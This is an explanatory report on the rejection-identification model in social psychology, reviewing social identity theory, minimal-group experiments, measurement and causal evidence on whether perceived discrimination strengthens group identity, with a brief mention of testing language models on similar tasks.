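# Rejection-identification: whether discrimination strengthens group identity, in people and in language models

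## Group identity and perceived discrimination: the ideas and how they are measured

Group identification is the degree to which membership of a group forms part of a person's self-concept and matters to them. Perceived discrimination is a person's belief that others treat them, or their group, unfairly because of group membership. This belief may overstate or understate how unfairly they are actually treated. *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans* (Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey, 1999) set out an influential account of how the two are connected, the rejection-identification model. In this model, perceiving pervasive discrimination directly harms well-being but also raises group identification, which protects well-being. Psychologists have since debated whether the model has the direction of causation right, and some researchers now ask whether language models, which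 are AI systems trained on large amounts of human text, show anything comparable.

### Social identity theory and self-categorization theory

Most of this research starts from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) defines social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. A woman who studies psychology, plays in a brass band and comes from a Welsh-speaking family could see psychologists, students, women, musicians or Welsh speakers as her own group, or ingroup, and other people as members of an outgroup.

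Tajfel and Turner assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that groups carry good or bad associations, and that a group's standing depends on comparison with particular other groups. It follows that people want their ingroup to compare well. If it compares badly, they will try to leave it for a better one, improve it, or both. Discrimination that makes a group identity unsatisfactory can therefore lead a person to leave the group or to identify with it more strongly.

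The theory supplemented an older one, in which Muzafer Sherif and others had argued that groups become hostile when their interests conflict, and that the conflict also strengthens loyalty within each group. If so, the most deprived groups should be the most attached to their own side. But Tajfel and Turner pointed out that studies of Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori had often found people rating their own group poorly and the dominant group well. Within about a decade, newer studies of the same peoples were finding a positive and sometimes militant group identity. Disadvantage alone could not explain both patterns, since the groups' objective deprivation had in many cases lessened by then.

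Turner's later self-categorization theory, set out in the 1980s, concerns which of her many group memberships the Welsh-speaking student has in mind at a given moment. This depends on the setting, and psychologists call the membership she has in mind "salient". The setting also affects whether that membership is flattering. In their review of this work, *Self and Social Identity*, Ellemers, Spears and Doosje (2002) described psychology students who felt good about their group when they compared its intelligence with that of arts students, or its creativity with that of physics students, but felt inferior when they compared themselves with arts students on creativity or physics students on intelligence.

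How strongly a person is tied to a group differs from how attractive the group is. Ellemers and colleagues gave the example of Baan, a Dutch software company whose employees mostly came from one small religious community. When profits collapsed, the staff began praying daily for the firm and stayed rather than leave for more stable employers. In this report, "group identification" means the strength of the tie.

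### The minimal-group experiments

Hornsey (2008), in *Social identity theory*, called it seemingly paradoxical that a theory about social context grew out of an experiment that removed that context. In that experiment, the minimal-group study, Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament (1971) started with groups that had no history, contact or conflict of interest, to find the minimum conditions under which people would favour their own group.

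Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they preferred. The experimenters then told each of them privately that they were, for instance, an overestimator or a member of the Klee group, but had actually assigned the groups at random. Each participant next divided money between pairs of other people, knowing only each person's code number and group label. Participants could not award money to themselves.

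The payment options came in grids designed to separate several motives. In an invented example, a participant chooses between giving 12 points to an ingroup member and 13 to an outgroup member, or giving them 8 and 3. A person who cares about total payout, or about their own group's payout, takes the first option. Only someone who wants their group to come out ahead takes the second. Tajfel and colleagues found that total payout had no significant effect on the choices and that ingroup profit had some. The gap between the groups had the clearest influence, even when widening it meant less money for the ingroup. Fairness also influenced the choices, so participants were not simply maximizing their group's advantage.

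Tajfel and Turner gave two replies to the objection that the teenagers guessed what the experimenters wanted. First, in reports after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act in line with it. Second, if a hint about groups is enough to produce competition, one still has to explain why it does not as easily produce fair shares, or a joint effort to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The second reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out that the participants followed a learned social norm about how groups behave. The 1971 paper itself discussed the results in terms of such a norm.

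The effect has held up in later studies. One found favouritism even when the experimenters openly assigned groups at random, which rules out the idea that participants were rewarding people with similar tastes. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found ingroup favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied between them. Researchers have since given language models versions of the same task. The minimal-group experiments test how a group label affects behaviour. They involve no mistreatment, so they don't show what happens to a person's attachment to a group when others treat it badly.

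### How members of low-status groups respond

Tajfel and Turner's account of low-status groups does address that, and it turns on three beliefs.

Permeability is the belief that a person can leave their group and be accepted in a higher-status one. Tajfel and Turner expected people who think group boundaries are permeable to try individual mobility, which means distancing themselves from their group and moving up alone. This leaves the group's status unchanged and weakens the group by reducing loyalty to it. The Welsh-speaking student might stop using Welsh in public and think of herself as simply British.

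Stability is the belief that the present ranking will last. Tajfel and Turner gave the example of two football teams that finish first and second in a league. Nobody disputes the ranking, but the teams remain rivals because the next season could end differently. When a ranking seems fixed, the lower group may stop comparing itself with the higher one.

Legitimacy is the belief that the ranking of groups is deserved. A group that loses a contest it regards as fair may accept its lower rank and even think better of the winners.

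People who cannot leave a low-status group can respond in two broad ways. The first, which Tajfel and Turner called social creativity, changes the terms of the comparison without changing who holds the resources. In a French study that they cite, children who had received poor materials for building a hut made things around the hut and competed on those instead. The slogan "Black is beautiful" keeps the characteristic and reverses its value. Members may also compare themselves with a group that is even worse off, which can create rivalry between two deprived groups. The second response is social competition, a direct challenge to the dominant group. Tajfel and Turner expected people to reject an inferior position fastest when they cannot leave the group and the ranking seems both unstable and illegitimate.

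In the 1979 chapter, mistreatment increases identification with the ingroup only if people believe that they cannot leave the group. Later writers sometimes attribute a less conditional claim to the theory. Branscombe and colleagues, for example, cite it for the statement that recognizing the majority's prejudice will increase identification with the ingroup.

Naomi Ellemers, a Dutch social psychologist, tested the claim about permeability in laboratory experiments from the late 1980s onwards. She and her colleagues sorted participants into groups and gave them invented feedback on their own ability and their group's standing. Some participants could move to another group and others could not. Members of low-status groups identified less with their group when they could move. In a further experiment that separated moving up from moving down, participants with high individual ability identified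 less with their group when they could move up.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. High-status participants identified with their group more than low-status ones overall, so low status in itself did not strengthen identification. The experiments compared open and closed group boundaries, so the result could mean either that open boundaries weaken identification or that closed ones strengthen it. They also varied the chance of moving between groups, not discrimination. Branscombe and colleagues linked the two by arguing that an expectation of prejudice is itself a powerful barrier to moving up. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

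The wider scheme has less support than its fame suggests. *Testing the basic socio-structural assumptions of social identity theory*, on women's leadership, reports solid evidence that identification matters to how people respond, but little and mixed evidence that permeability, stability and legitimacy lead people to use the particular strategies the theory predicts.

### Measuring identification and perceived discrimination

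Researchers usually measure identification by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements, then averaging the answers. Branscombe and colleagues gave 139 African American participants 14 statements from a scale by the psychologist Jean Phinney, such as "I have a strong sense of belonging to my own ethnic group". Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the average was 3.32, so most of the sample was already near the top of the scale.

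Self-categorization requires a different kind of question because it concerns which label a person chooses. In *Effects of identifiability in the long run*, Branscombe and Postmes asked 126 African American women at the University of Kansas to choose whether "being American" or "being Black" was more important to who they were. They measured attachment to other Black people separately, so a woman could feel strongly attached and still choose "American".

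Branscombe and colleagues measured perceived discrimination in two ways. The shorter measure asked participants how far they agreed with two statements about their lives so far, including "I feel like I am personally a victim of society because of my race". The longer one measured attribution to prejudice, the tendency to explain a bad outcome by someone else's prejudice rather than by one's own conduct or chance. Participants read ten short scenes and estimated, as a percentage, how far racial prejudice would be the cause if each event happened to them. The average was 82% for an estate agent who shows a buyer homes only in exclusively Black areas, 47% for a boss who says the participant is performing worse than colleagues, and 62% across all ten scenes. The researchers had first checked with 34 other African American participants that people would regard such treatment as illegitimate if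 prejudice was behind it.

All of these items concern personal discrimination, which is unfair treatment of oneself, rather than group discrimination, which is unfair treatment of one's group in general. The Welsh-speaking student may be sure that employers look down on Welsh speakers but also sure that no employer has ever looked down on her. According to Bourguignon, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2015), in *When does it hurt?*, research shows that personal and group discrimination have distinct effects on self-esteem, with the harm coming from the personal kind, and the link also depends on how permeable people think the boundary between groups is. A study that measures only perceived personal discrimination is therefore weak evidence about the effects of perceived group discrimination, and vice versa.

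The salience of race during the study may also have raised the scores. Branscombe and colleagues recruited about half their sample through the Black Student Union, churches and other mainly African American organizations, and an African American experimenter made each request. If self-categorization theory is right, such a setting could by itself make racial identity more salient.

### What each kind of study can show about cause

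A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Branscombe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between identification and the two statements about past discrimination. The correlation between identification and the ten scenes was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. Even a strong correlation would not show that discrimination strengthens identity. People with a strong identity might notice more discrimination, or something else, such as having parents who talk a lot about race, might produce both.

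A mediation model divides a relationship into a direct path and a path that runs through a third variable. Let *a* be the change in identification that goes with one more unit of perceived discrimination. Let *b* be the change in well-being that goes with one more unit of identification among people who perceive equal discrimination, and let *c* be the direct change in well-being that goes with discrimination among people who identify equally. In a simple linear model:

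total effect of discrimination on well-being = *c* + (*a* × *b*)

Suppose *c* is −0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6 (again, invented figures). The indirect effect is then +0.3 and the total effect is −0.1. In this model, discrimination does considerable harm and identification offsets most of it, but someone who looked only at the total would conclude that discrimination hardly matters. Branscombe and colleagues made this point to explain why near-zero correlations between perceived prejudice and well-being did not refute their model.

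However, the same calculation works whichever way the causes run, so if all the answers come from one questionnaire, the directions of the causal arrows are assumptions. Researchers often respond by fitting models with different arrows and comparing how well each reproduces the observed correlations. Branscombe and Postmes did this and found that a model running from rejection to identification fitted their data much better than two models with the order changed. This is evidence against those two models, but it does not rule out a common cause that nobody measured, and models with different arrows can fit the same data equally well.

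A panel survey asks the same people the same questions on two or more occasions. The researcher can then check whether perceived discrimination on the first occasion predicts identification on the second, after allowing for how strongly each person identified to begin with, and can run the same check in the other direction. If only one of the two predictions holds, that is evidence, but not proof, about which comes first. An event between the surveys, such as a hostile election campaign, may change both measures. The effect may also take only days, so it could be missed when the surveys are a year apart. If some people always score high on both measures, their stable difference from everyone else can look like an effect over time unless the analysis separates it from changes within each person.

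In an experiment, the researcher changes one thing and randomly assigns who receives the change, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. This gives the strongest evidence about direction, which is why Ellemers's results are strong evidence despite the artificial groups. But researchers cannot assign anyone a lifetime of discrimination. They can change what people read or expect for a few minutes, or create laboratory groups which, as Ellemers and colleagues noted, have "no history and no future" and attract little commitment. An experiment also tests only the effects of what the researcher assigned. If it raises perceived discrimination, it can establish the effect on identification (*a* in the equation), but not whether identification then protects well-being (*b*). The evidence for *b* remains correlational until someone varies identification itself.

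## The case that discrimination strengthens group identity

According to the rejection-identification model, people who expect a powerful majority to reject them cannot look to it for belonging, so they have to find it elsewhere, most likely in their own group. Branscombe and colleagues suggested that embracing one's own group may be the best response to such exclusion.

### How the model works

The model applies to prejudice that people regard as pervasive, meaning that they expect to meet it in many settings and for a long time. Suppose the Welsh-speaking student concludes that most employers look down on Welsh speakers. Branscombe and colleagues would expect this belief to lower her well-being and make her more hostile to English speakers. They would also expect it to strengthen her identification with Welsh speakers, which would partly offset the loss of well-being.

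The damage has two sources. Rejection hurts, especially when it comes from the people who hold most of the power and prestige. Pervasive prejudice also takes away control. A student who thinks one employer is prejudiced can apply to another, but if she thinks most of them are, she can't avoid the prejudice through her own actions.

Identification rises because other Welsh speakers will not reject her for speaking Welsh. In *Moving Toward or Away From a Group Identity*, Branscombe, Fernández and colleagues (2012) write that fellow members offer comfort after a bad experience, and that a person can take pride in how the group copes. The group also supplies fairer standards of comparison. In the 1999 paper, however, Branscombe and her co-authors accepted that African American identity also has a celebratory side that has nothing to do with stigma.

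In the rejection-identification model, perceived prejudice increases both identification with the minority group and hostility toward the dominant group. Hostility rises because prejudice threatens the minority group's standing and because people who feel entitled to equal treatment see it as unjust. When many members of the dominant group seem prejudiced, resentment should spread from individuals to the whole group. Identification and hostility do not cause each other in the model, so a strong minority identity is not itself a source of hostility.

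The model predicts stronger identification only when people see the prejudice as illegitimate and have little prospect of escaping it. The 2012 chapter by Branscombe and colleagues illustrates the second condition with a study by Garstka and others on age discrimination. Young and older adults reported similar amounts of age discrimination and similarly low status compared with the middle-aged. Perceived discrimination was associated with stronger identification only among the older adults, who cannot leave their age group, whereas young adults eventually will. This is the pattern the model predicts, although the two groups differ in many other ways. In another study cited there, women who blamed bad treatment at work on sexism identified more with women in general, but only if their workplace was segregated.

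Rejection by their own group can prevent people from responding to discrimination by identifying more strongly with that group. Black Americans who live and work mainly among White people sometimes find that other Black people regard them as disloyal, which leaves them with no obvious group to turn to. Moving closer to the group can also cut people off from mainstream opportunities, and a group that visibly values its own identity may provoke more hostility from the dominant group.

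### The 1999 study of African Americans

Branscombe and colleagues tested the whole model on questionnaires from their 139 African American participants, who were aged 17 to 49, with an average age of 22. The questionnaire included ten ambiguous scenes. The average attribution to racial prejudice was 72% for a waiter who takes everyone else's order first and 48% for a police officer who refuses to cancel a parking ticket. Responses to the scenes and to the two statements about past discrimination measured how far each person saw prejudice as a stable feature of life.

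The researchers used ten more statements to measure hostility towards White people, for example about using insulting names for them. They measured personal well-being with a standard self-esteem scale and by asking how often participants felt negative emotions such as sadness and helplessness. For collective well-being, they asked how glad participants were to belong to their social groups and how worthy they felt as members.

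They then used structural equation modelling, which estimates all the links in a model at once. It also combines related measures into a latent factor, a variable that represents what the measures have in common. The factor for perceived prejudice combined the ten scenes with the two statements. These two measures correlated at 0.42, so they overlapped but were far from interchangeable.

The model fitted the 130 complete questionnaires very well, with a comparative fit index of 0.985 out of a maximum of 1 (researchers usually accept anything above 0.90). Every predicted link was statistically significant and ran in the predicted direction. Participants who saw more prejudice had lower well-being, more hostility to White people and stronger identification, and stronger identifiers had higher well-being. The total effect of perceived prejudice, which combines the direct harm with the indirect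 benefit through identification, was −0.26 for personal well-being and −0.16 for collective well-being. These effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. Identification therefore made up for only part of the harm.

Invented figures show how strong the benefit from identification would have to be to cancel the harm. Suppose that the direct effect of perceived prejudice on well-being is −0.35, that perceived prejudice raises identification by 0.30, and that identification raises well-being by 0.40, all in standard deviations. Then:

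- direct effect: −0.35
- indirect effect: 0.30 × 0.40 = +0.12
- total effect: −0.35 + 0.12 = −0.23

Here identification offsets about a third of the harm. To cancel all of it, perceived prejudice would have to raise identification by almost 0.9 standard deviations, far more than anyone has observed. An indirect effect is the product of two numbers that are usually well below 1, so it tends to be small. It can nearly cancel the direct harm only if that harm is weak or the links through identification are unusually strong.

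In the 1999 data, identification may come close to offsetting the direct effect of perceived prejudice on one outcome, how glad people were to belong to their groups. A simpler analysis of that outcome gave a coefficient of −0.12 for perceived prejudice and +0.48 for identification. If perceived prejudice raised identification by 0.25, the indirect effect would be +0.12, which would cancel the direct effect. But the 0.48 is partly an artefact of the questions, because someone who reports "a strong sense of belonging to my own ethnic group" will almost inevitably also report being glad to belong to their social groups. For personal self-esteem, where the questions overlap less, the coefficient for identification was 0.22.

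Branscombe and colleagues also tested rival explanations. One was that people who already identify strongly with their group are quicker to see prejudice. When the researchers added a link from identification to perceived prejudice, it was 0.06 and not significant, while the link from perceived prejudice to identification remained significant. Another was that unhappy people perceive more prejudice. The links from well-being to perceived prejudice (−0.24) and to hostility (−0.21) were not significant.

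These tests are weaker than they look. The model in which unhappiness comes first fitted the data about as well as a model can, with a comparative fit index of 1.000. The researchers rejected it because its links were not significant, but a real effect of −0.24, nearly as large as the −0.26 they reported for their own model, could easily miss significance with only 130 people.

The test of the reverse link is also hard to interpret. Estimating effects in both directions from one questionnaire generally requires a third variable that influences only one of the two, and the study had no obvious variable of this kind. Adding a link to a model should also improve its fit or leave it unchanged, but here the fit became slightly worse, so the two models must have differed in some other way too.

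The evidence for the central link is also narrow. Identification correlated reliably only with the two statements about past discrimination, not with the ten scenes, which concerned future events. The theory emphasizes the expectation of further prejudice, so the scenes should have shown the stronger link. Hostility, by contrast, correlated 0.43 with both measures. The study therefore supports the prediction about hostility better than the prediction about identification, which gave the model its name.

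Branscombe and colleagues acknowledged that their main limitation was a correlational design. Researchers then used experiments and panel surveys of students to test whether perceived prejudice comes before stronger group identity. In one experiment, researchers told people with body piercings to expect discrimination.

### Whether blaming prejudice protects self-esteem

The model's claim of direct harm was controversial when Branscombe and colleagues proposed it. Ten years earlier, the psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major had pointed out that stigmatized groups rarely have lower self-esteem than others, although several theories imply that they should. One of their explanations was that members of these groups can blame prejudice for their setbacks. A woman whose boss turns her down for promotion can blame his sexism rather than her own ability. Psychologists call this discounting,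 because people give less weight to their own failings when there is a plausible outside cause.

The early evidence was modest. In an experiment that Crocker, Major and two colleagues published in 1991, a fictitious male evaluator criticized essays written by women. Women who had reason to think he was sexist were in a better mood afterwards than the others, but their self-esteem was no higher. In a second experiment, Black participants received feedback from a White evaluator and were led to believe that he either could or could not see them. After negative feedback, those who thought he could see them had slightly higher self-esteem, but the difference was not significant.

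Branscombe and colleagues replied that the claim might hold for one isolated event, because blaming a single bigot leaves a person's prospects elsewhere intact. They argued that blaming a whole society damages those prospects, and does so over group membership, which is part of who the person is and cannot be shed. But the original claim was sometimes broader. *Perceiving Discrimination Against One's Gender Group has Different Implications for Well-Being* (Schmitt, Branscombe and colleagues, 2002) quotes a passage from the 1991 paper suggesting that people who generally believe others discriminate against them may have higher self-esteem as a result.

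The 1999 data did not support that broader version. When the researchers left identification out, the links from perceived prejudice to personal and collective well-being were −0.15 and −0.19. Neither was significant, but both were in the direction of harm. The 2012 chapter by Branscombe and colleagues describes an experiment in which women who attributed a bad outcome to pervasive discrimination had lower self-esteem than women who attributed the same outcome to an isolated case.

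Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, allow a better test. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (Schmitt et al., 2014) first combined 328 correlational results from 144,246 people. The average correlation between perceived discrimination and well-being was −0.23. In studies that followed people over time and controlled for their earlier well-being, it was −0.15. This weakens, but does not rule out, the explanation that unhappy people simply report more discrimination.

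They then combined 54 results from experiments with 2,640 participants. Experiments that led people to see discrimination against their group as widespread lowered well-being by 0.25 standard deviations. Other experiments compared people who blamed discrimination for a particular setback with people who blamed themselves. The two groups' well-being differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

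*The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2023) updated this work with 73 experimental studies and 12,097 participants. It covered a wider range of experiments, including some that compared discrimination with a neutral experience. Discrimination worsened mental health by 0.30 standard deviations overall, by 0.55 when it was pervasive and by 0.25 when it was a single event. In the experiments closest to Crocker and Major's original claim, people who blamed a setback on discrimination did only 0.02 standard deviations worse than people who blamed themselves, a difference that was again indistinguishable from zero.

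So the discounting claim fails even for single setbacks, where Branscombe and colleagues were prepared to accept it. On average, blaming prejudice for a setback is neither better nor worse for people than blaming themselves. That average may hide differences between situations. Emmer and colleagues note that in current versions of the theory, the protection is no longer automatic but depends on factors such as how obvious and how rare the discrimination seems. Perceived legitimacy also matters. In one of Crocker and Major's own experiments, overweight women whom a man had rejected blamed their weight and felt worse than other rejected women, apparently because they thought the rejection was fair.

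The contrast between pervasive and isolated discrimination is better supported, particularly for self-esteem and related feelings such as shame. Single events had almost no effect on these (−0.05, not significant), but pervasive discrimination had a sizeable one (−0.47). However, the methods also differed. Experiments on single events often stage an unfair encounter in the laboratory, which tends to have little effect, whereas experiments on pervasive discrimination mostly ask people to read about it or imagine it. When both kinds of experiment used reading or imagining, the effects were much closer, at 0.52 for pervasive discrimination and 0.42 for single events. Only about a tenth of the results concerned pervasive discrimination, and most participants were young, well-educated women.

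Emmer and colleagues also provide experimental evidence for the prediction about hostility. Discrimination increased anger and hostility by 0.66 standard deviations, its largest effect on any outcome they examined. These measures mostly concern how people feel in the minutes after an experiment, so they don't show that discrimination causes lasting resentment of a whole group.

### How much identification helps

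According to the rejection-identification model, discrimination harms people but also strengthens their identification with their group, which then protects them. Support for the claims about identification varies from group to group. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination*, a study of people with hearing and visual impairments, lists supportive findings for women, older adults, and Black and Latino Americans, but also several studies that support the model only partly and some that do not support it at all.

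Researchers have tested whether group identity protects well-being in two ways that are easy to confuse. The rejection-identification model describes mediation, in which discrimination raises identification, which in turn raises well-being. Other studies test moderation, or whether discrimination does less harm to people who identify strongly with their group. A group identity could raise everyone's well-being by the same amount, which would fit the mediation claim, without making anyone less sensitive to discrimination. According to the study of people with impairments, the 2014 meta-analysis found no significant moderation in 46% of its samples. This counts against the popular idea that identity makes discrimination less harmful, but it does not refute the rejection-identification model.

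Group identification is modestly linked to well-being. *Basque Ethnic Identity and Collective Empowerment* cites a meta-analysis in which ethnic identity had a correlation of 0.17 with well-being. It also cites a meta-analysis on depression, in which identifying with a stigmatized group gave less protection than identifying with a group that carries no stigma. The second finding fits poorly with the rejection-identification model, which is about members of stigmatized groups.

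A rough calculation suggests that identification makes up for only a small part of the harm from discrimination, even if all the causes run in the direction the model requires. The calculation combines figures from different populations. The 2014 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.24 between perceived discrimination and well-being in disadvantaged groups. If identification correlates 0.17 with well-being and 0.26 with perceived discrimination, as in the 1999 study, the direct effect of discrimination is about −0.30 and the indirect effect about +0.06. Identification would then offset around a fifth of the harm. It would offset less than a tenth if its correlation with perceived discrimination were 0.09, as in the ten scenes.

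This matters for the practical advice Branscombe and colleagues drew from their results. They opposed encouraging people to see less prejudice, even if doing so would make them happier, because people who do not recognize discrimination will not organize against it. They preferred multicultural policies, which make it easier for minorities to value their own group. Such policies may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the evidence suggests that reducing discrimination would do far more for well-being than strengthening identity in response to it.

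### Women and men

If pervasive rejection drives the process, members of privileged groups should respond differently to discrimination. A man may think he has lost out because of his sex, but he is less likely to expect discrimination wherever he goes or to conclude that society has little regard for men. Thinking about disadvantage can even benefit members of privileged groups. In earlier work by Branscombe, men who listed ways their sex had held them back reported higher self-esteem than men who listed its benefits.

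Schmitt and colleagues tested the prediction in 2002 on 220 female and 203 male undergraduates. They measured perceived discrimination in four ways: disadvantages faced by the participant's own sex, privileges of the other sex, personal experience of discrimination, and responses to six ambiguous scenes like those in the 1999 study. Women scored higher than men on all four measures, averaging 6.2 against 3.9 on the eight-point scale for disadvantages faced by their own sex.

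The model fitted the women's answers. Women who perceived more discrimination had lower well-being but identified more strongly with women, which was linked to higher well-being. The total effect of perceived discrimination on well-being was −0.15, so identification again offset only part of the harm. Among men, identification was also linked to higher well-being, but perceived discrimination was not significantly linked to either identification or well-being.

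An experiment by Schmitt and Branscombe supports the claim that discrimination harms disadvantaged groups more than advantaged ones. Students imagined a professor who treated them badly, either because he was prejudiced against their sex or because he was unpleasant to everyone. Women and men felt equally bad about the generally unpleasant professor, but women felt worse than men about the prejudiced one. In the 2014 meta-analysis, which covered many kinds of group, perceived discrimination and well-being had a correlation of −0.24 for disadvantaged groups and −0.10 for advantaged ones. In the experiments that Emmer and colleagues combined, the effects were 0.34 and 0.16, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

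The difference in identification is less certain, because Schmitt and colleagues did not directly test whether the link between discrimination and identification was stronger in women than in men. They showed that a model with the same values for both sexes fitted badly, but that comparison covered 29 values at once, many of them unrelated to this link. A link that is significant in one group but not the other may still be about the same size in both.

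Women who thought that men were privileged felt somewhat more positive about being women, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.27 for the four statements about identification. Men who thought that women were privileged also felt more positive about being men, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.22. Men who reported more personal experience of discrimination were more depressed, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.13 among women.

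Among women, personal experience of discrimination was almost uncorrelated with identification (correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.09). It was associated with lower self-esteem and more anxiety, but the belief that men are privileged was not. Personal mistreatment may therefore cause distress, while awareness of an unequal society may strengthen identity. A latent factor that merges the two would hide this difference. In the 1999 study, however, the statements about personal experience were the ones that correlated with identification.

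The two studies also used "identification" to mean different things. The 1999 study measured attachment and belonging. The 2002 study measured whether people liked, valued and were proud of being a woman or a man, which is closer to how attractive a group is than to how strongly a person is tied to it.

Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model for women in which identification leads them to perceive more discrimination. It fitted exactly as well as their original model, and the link from identification to perceived discrimination was significant, at 0.17. The fit had to be equal, because both models link every pair of the same three variables and differ only in the direction of one link. The researchers argued that if identity made people notice discrimination, it should do so in men as well as in women. But women have more discrimination to notice, so a strong identity could well affect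 their perceptions more.

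## The case that identity comes first, or that rejection drives people away

Perceived discrimination and group identification tend to rise together, but this could be because people who identify strongly with their group notice more discrimination. If so, identification comes first, the reverse of the order in the rejection-identification model. A separate objection is that rejection can weaken identification. Some people who feel rejected come to identify less with their country, and others distance themselves from the group targeted by the prejudice.

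### Whether strong identifiers notice more discrimination

People seldom know for certain why someone treated them badly. When a firm turns down the Welsh-speaking student, she will blame discrimination only if she thinks the decision was unfair and had something to do with her being a Welsh speaker. Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002), in *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination*, argue that people more readily connect bad treatment to their group when the group is central to how they see themselves, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. They report that among Latino American students, identification correlated at 0.43 with perceived personal discrimination and at 0.55 with perceived discrimination against the group. Both correlations are well above the 0.26 in the 1999 study of African Americans.

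Psychologists who study adolescents have a developmental version of this argument, the identification-attribution model. Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026) explain in *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination* that young people who explore their ethnic background learn how others have treated their group, and may then recognize similar treatment in their own lives.

Major, Quinton and Schmader tested the argument in an experiment published in 2003. They first measured how strongly female participants identified with women. Each participant then took a creativity test in a group of four that included two actors, a woman and a man. A male graduate student would supposedly mark the tests and choose a leader for the next task. While they waited, the female actor made one of three remarks: that she had an appointment across campus, that her friends said the marker "grades guys and girls differently",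 or that he was prejudiced and always picked a man. Every participant then received a low mark and learned she would not be leader. Those who had heard the third remark also learned the job had gone to the man.

Women rarely blamed sex discrimination for their result after the neutral remark and readily blamed it after the blunt one, however strongly they identified with women. Identification mattered only after the ambiguous remark, when strong identifiers blamed discrimination more than weak identifiers did, and as much as strong identifiers did after the blunt one.

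Operario and Fiske had found something similar in 2001 with Asian, African and Latino American participants. A White woman working for the researchers moved her chair away from the participant, avoided eye contact and left after 30 seconds. Participants who identified strongly with their ethnic group were more likely to think she was prejudiced than those who identified weakly. The difference was largest when she had earlier seemed to welcome diversity, so her rudeness had no obvious explanation.

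In both experiments the researchers randomly assigned the cues to prejudice, but not how strongly participants identified with their group. They knew the strength of that identification beforehand, so rejection in the laboratory cannot have caused it, but earlier rejection may have. A woman who has lost jobs to sexism may as a result identify more with women and be quicker to suspect sexism when a man gives her a low mark. Defenders of the rejection-identification model can therefore accept both findings.

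A more direct test has to change identity itself. Quinton and Major did this, if only for a few minutes, by asking women to rate how well six adjectives described either themselves or women in general. All the women then received poor marks on a test they thought a man had graded. Those who had rated women in general blamed sex discrimination more, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

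*The Role of Racial Identity in Perceived Racial Discrimination* (Sellers and Shelton, 2003) provides better evidence about the order of events. The researchers surveyed 267 African American college students twice about the discrimination they perceived and their racial centrality, which is how large a part race plays in a person's self-concept. Students with higher centrality in the first survey reported more discrimination in the second, even after the researchers controlled for the discrimination reported in the first.

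However, the extra discrimination may have been real. Students for whom race is central may talk about it more or join Black organizations, and so attract more hostility. In six experiments published in 2009, Kaiser and Pratt-Hyatt found that White people reacted more negatively to minority members who identified strongly with their group than to those who did not. Identity would still come first in this case, but it would change how others treat the students rather than how the students interpret that treatment.

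Weak identifiers may also miss discrimination that does occur. Major and colleagues describe a study in which Aboriginal Canadians talked to a White partner who had scored high or low on a prejudice scale. Those with a prejudiced partner felt more uncomfortable and were more self-critical, but did not rate the partner as more prejudiced. People can also overestimate discrimination. In another study, women who were especially sensitive to sexism looked through 24 newspaper headlines and estimated that about eight concerned sexism, when six did. Less sensitive women got the number about right.

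Eccleston and Major (2006), in *Attributions to Discrimination and Self-Esteem*, compared the two accounts. They gave 160 Latino students in California five of the ten ambiguous scenes from the 1999 study. On average, the students estimated a 36% chance that ethnic prejudice was the cause. They then assumed that each event was discrimination and rated, among other things, how severe its effects on them would be and how many areas of their lives it would affect.

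In the researchers' "group identity lens" model, people who identify strongly with their group are quicker to blame discrimination, people who blame discrimination think it more harmful, and thinking it harmful lowers self-esteem. The coefficients for these three links were 0.33, 0.36 and −0.18, and the model fitted the answers very well, with a comparative fit index of 1.00. In a "group identity resource" model, based on the rejection-identification account, blaming discrimination leads people to identify more strongly with their group, which makes discrimination seem less harmful. This model fitted badly, with an index of 0.76, and contrary to its prediction, people who identified strongly thought discrimination more harmful.

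This comparison did not really test whether identification or blaming discrimination comes first, though the result looks like a defeat for rejection-identification. The resource model had no direct link between blaming discrimination and thinking it harmful, although the two clearly went together, so their relationship had to run entirely through identification. That alone would make the model fit badly. It also included the assumption that identification makes discrimination seem milder, which is not part of the 1999 model. In the lens model, reversing the arrow between identification and blame would not change the fit. Eccleston and Major say that their data cannot establish a causal order.

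Both accounts may be right. Major and colleagues accept that perceived discrimination can strengthen identification and argue only that stronger identification can also lead people to perceive more discrimination. This reverse link was close to zero in the 1999 data, which favors the rejection-identification model, although those data came from a single questionnaire. If the influence does run both ways, a correlation from one survey overstates how much discrimination strengthens identity. The earlier rough estimate that identification offset about a fifth of the harm was based on attributing the whole correlation of 0.26 to discrimination. If half of it arose because strong identifiers notice more discrimination, identification would offset only about a tenth.

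### When rejection weakens national identity

Jasinskaja-Lahti, Liebkind and Solheim proposed the rejection-disidentification model in 2009. According to the model, immigrants who feel rejected by the majority identify less with the nation, and this makes them more negative towards the majority. If the model applies in Wales, a student who thinks that English people look down on her would come to feel less British. The model concerns her British identity, so she could still feel as Welsh as before, or more so.

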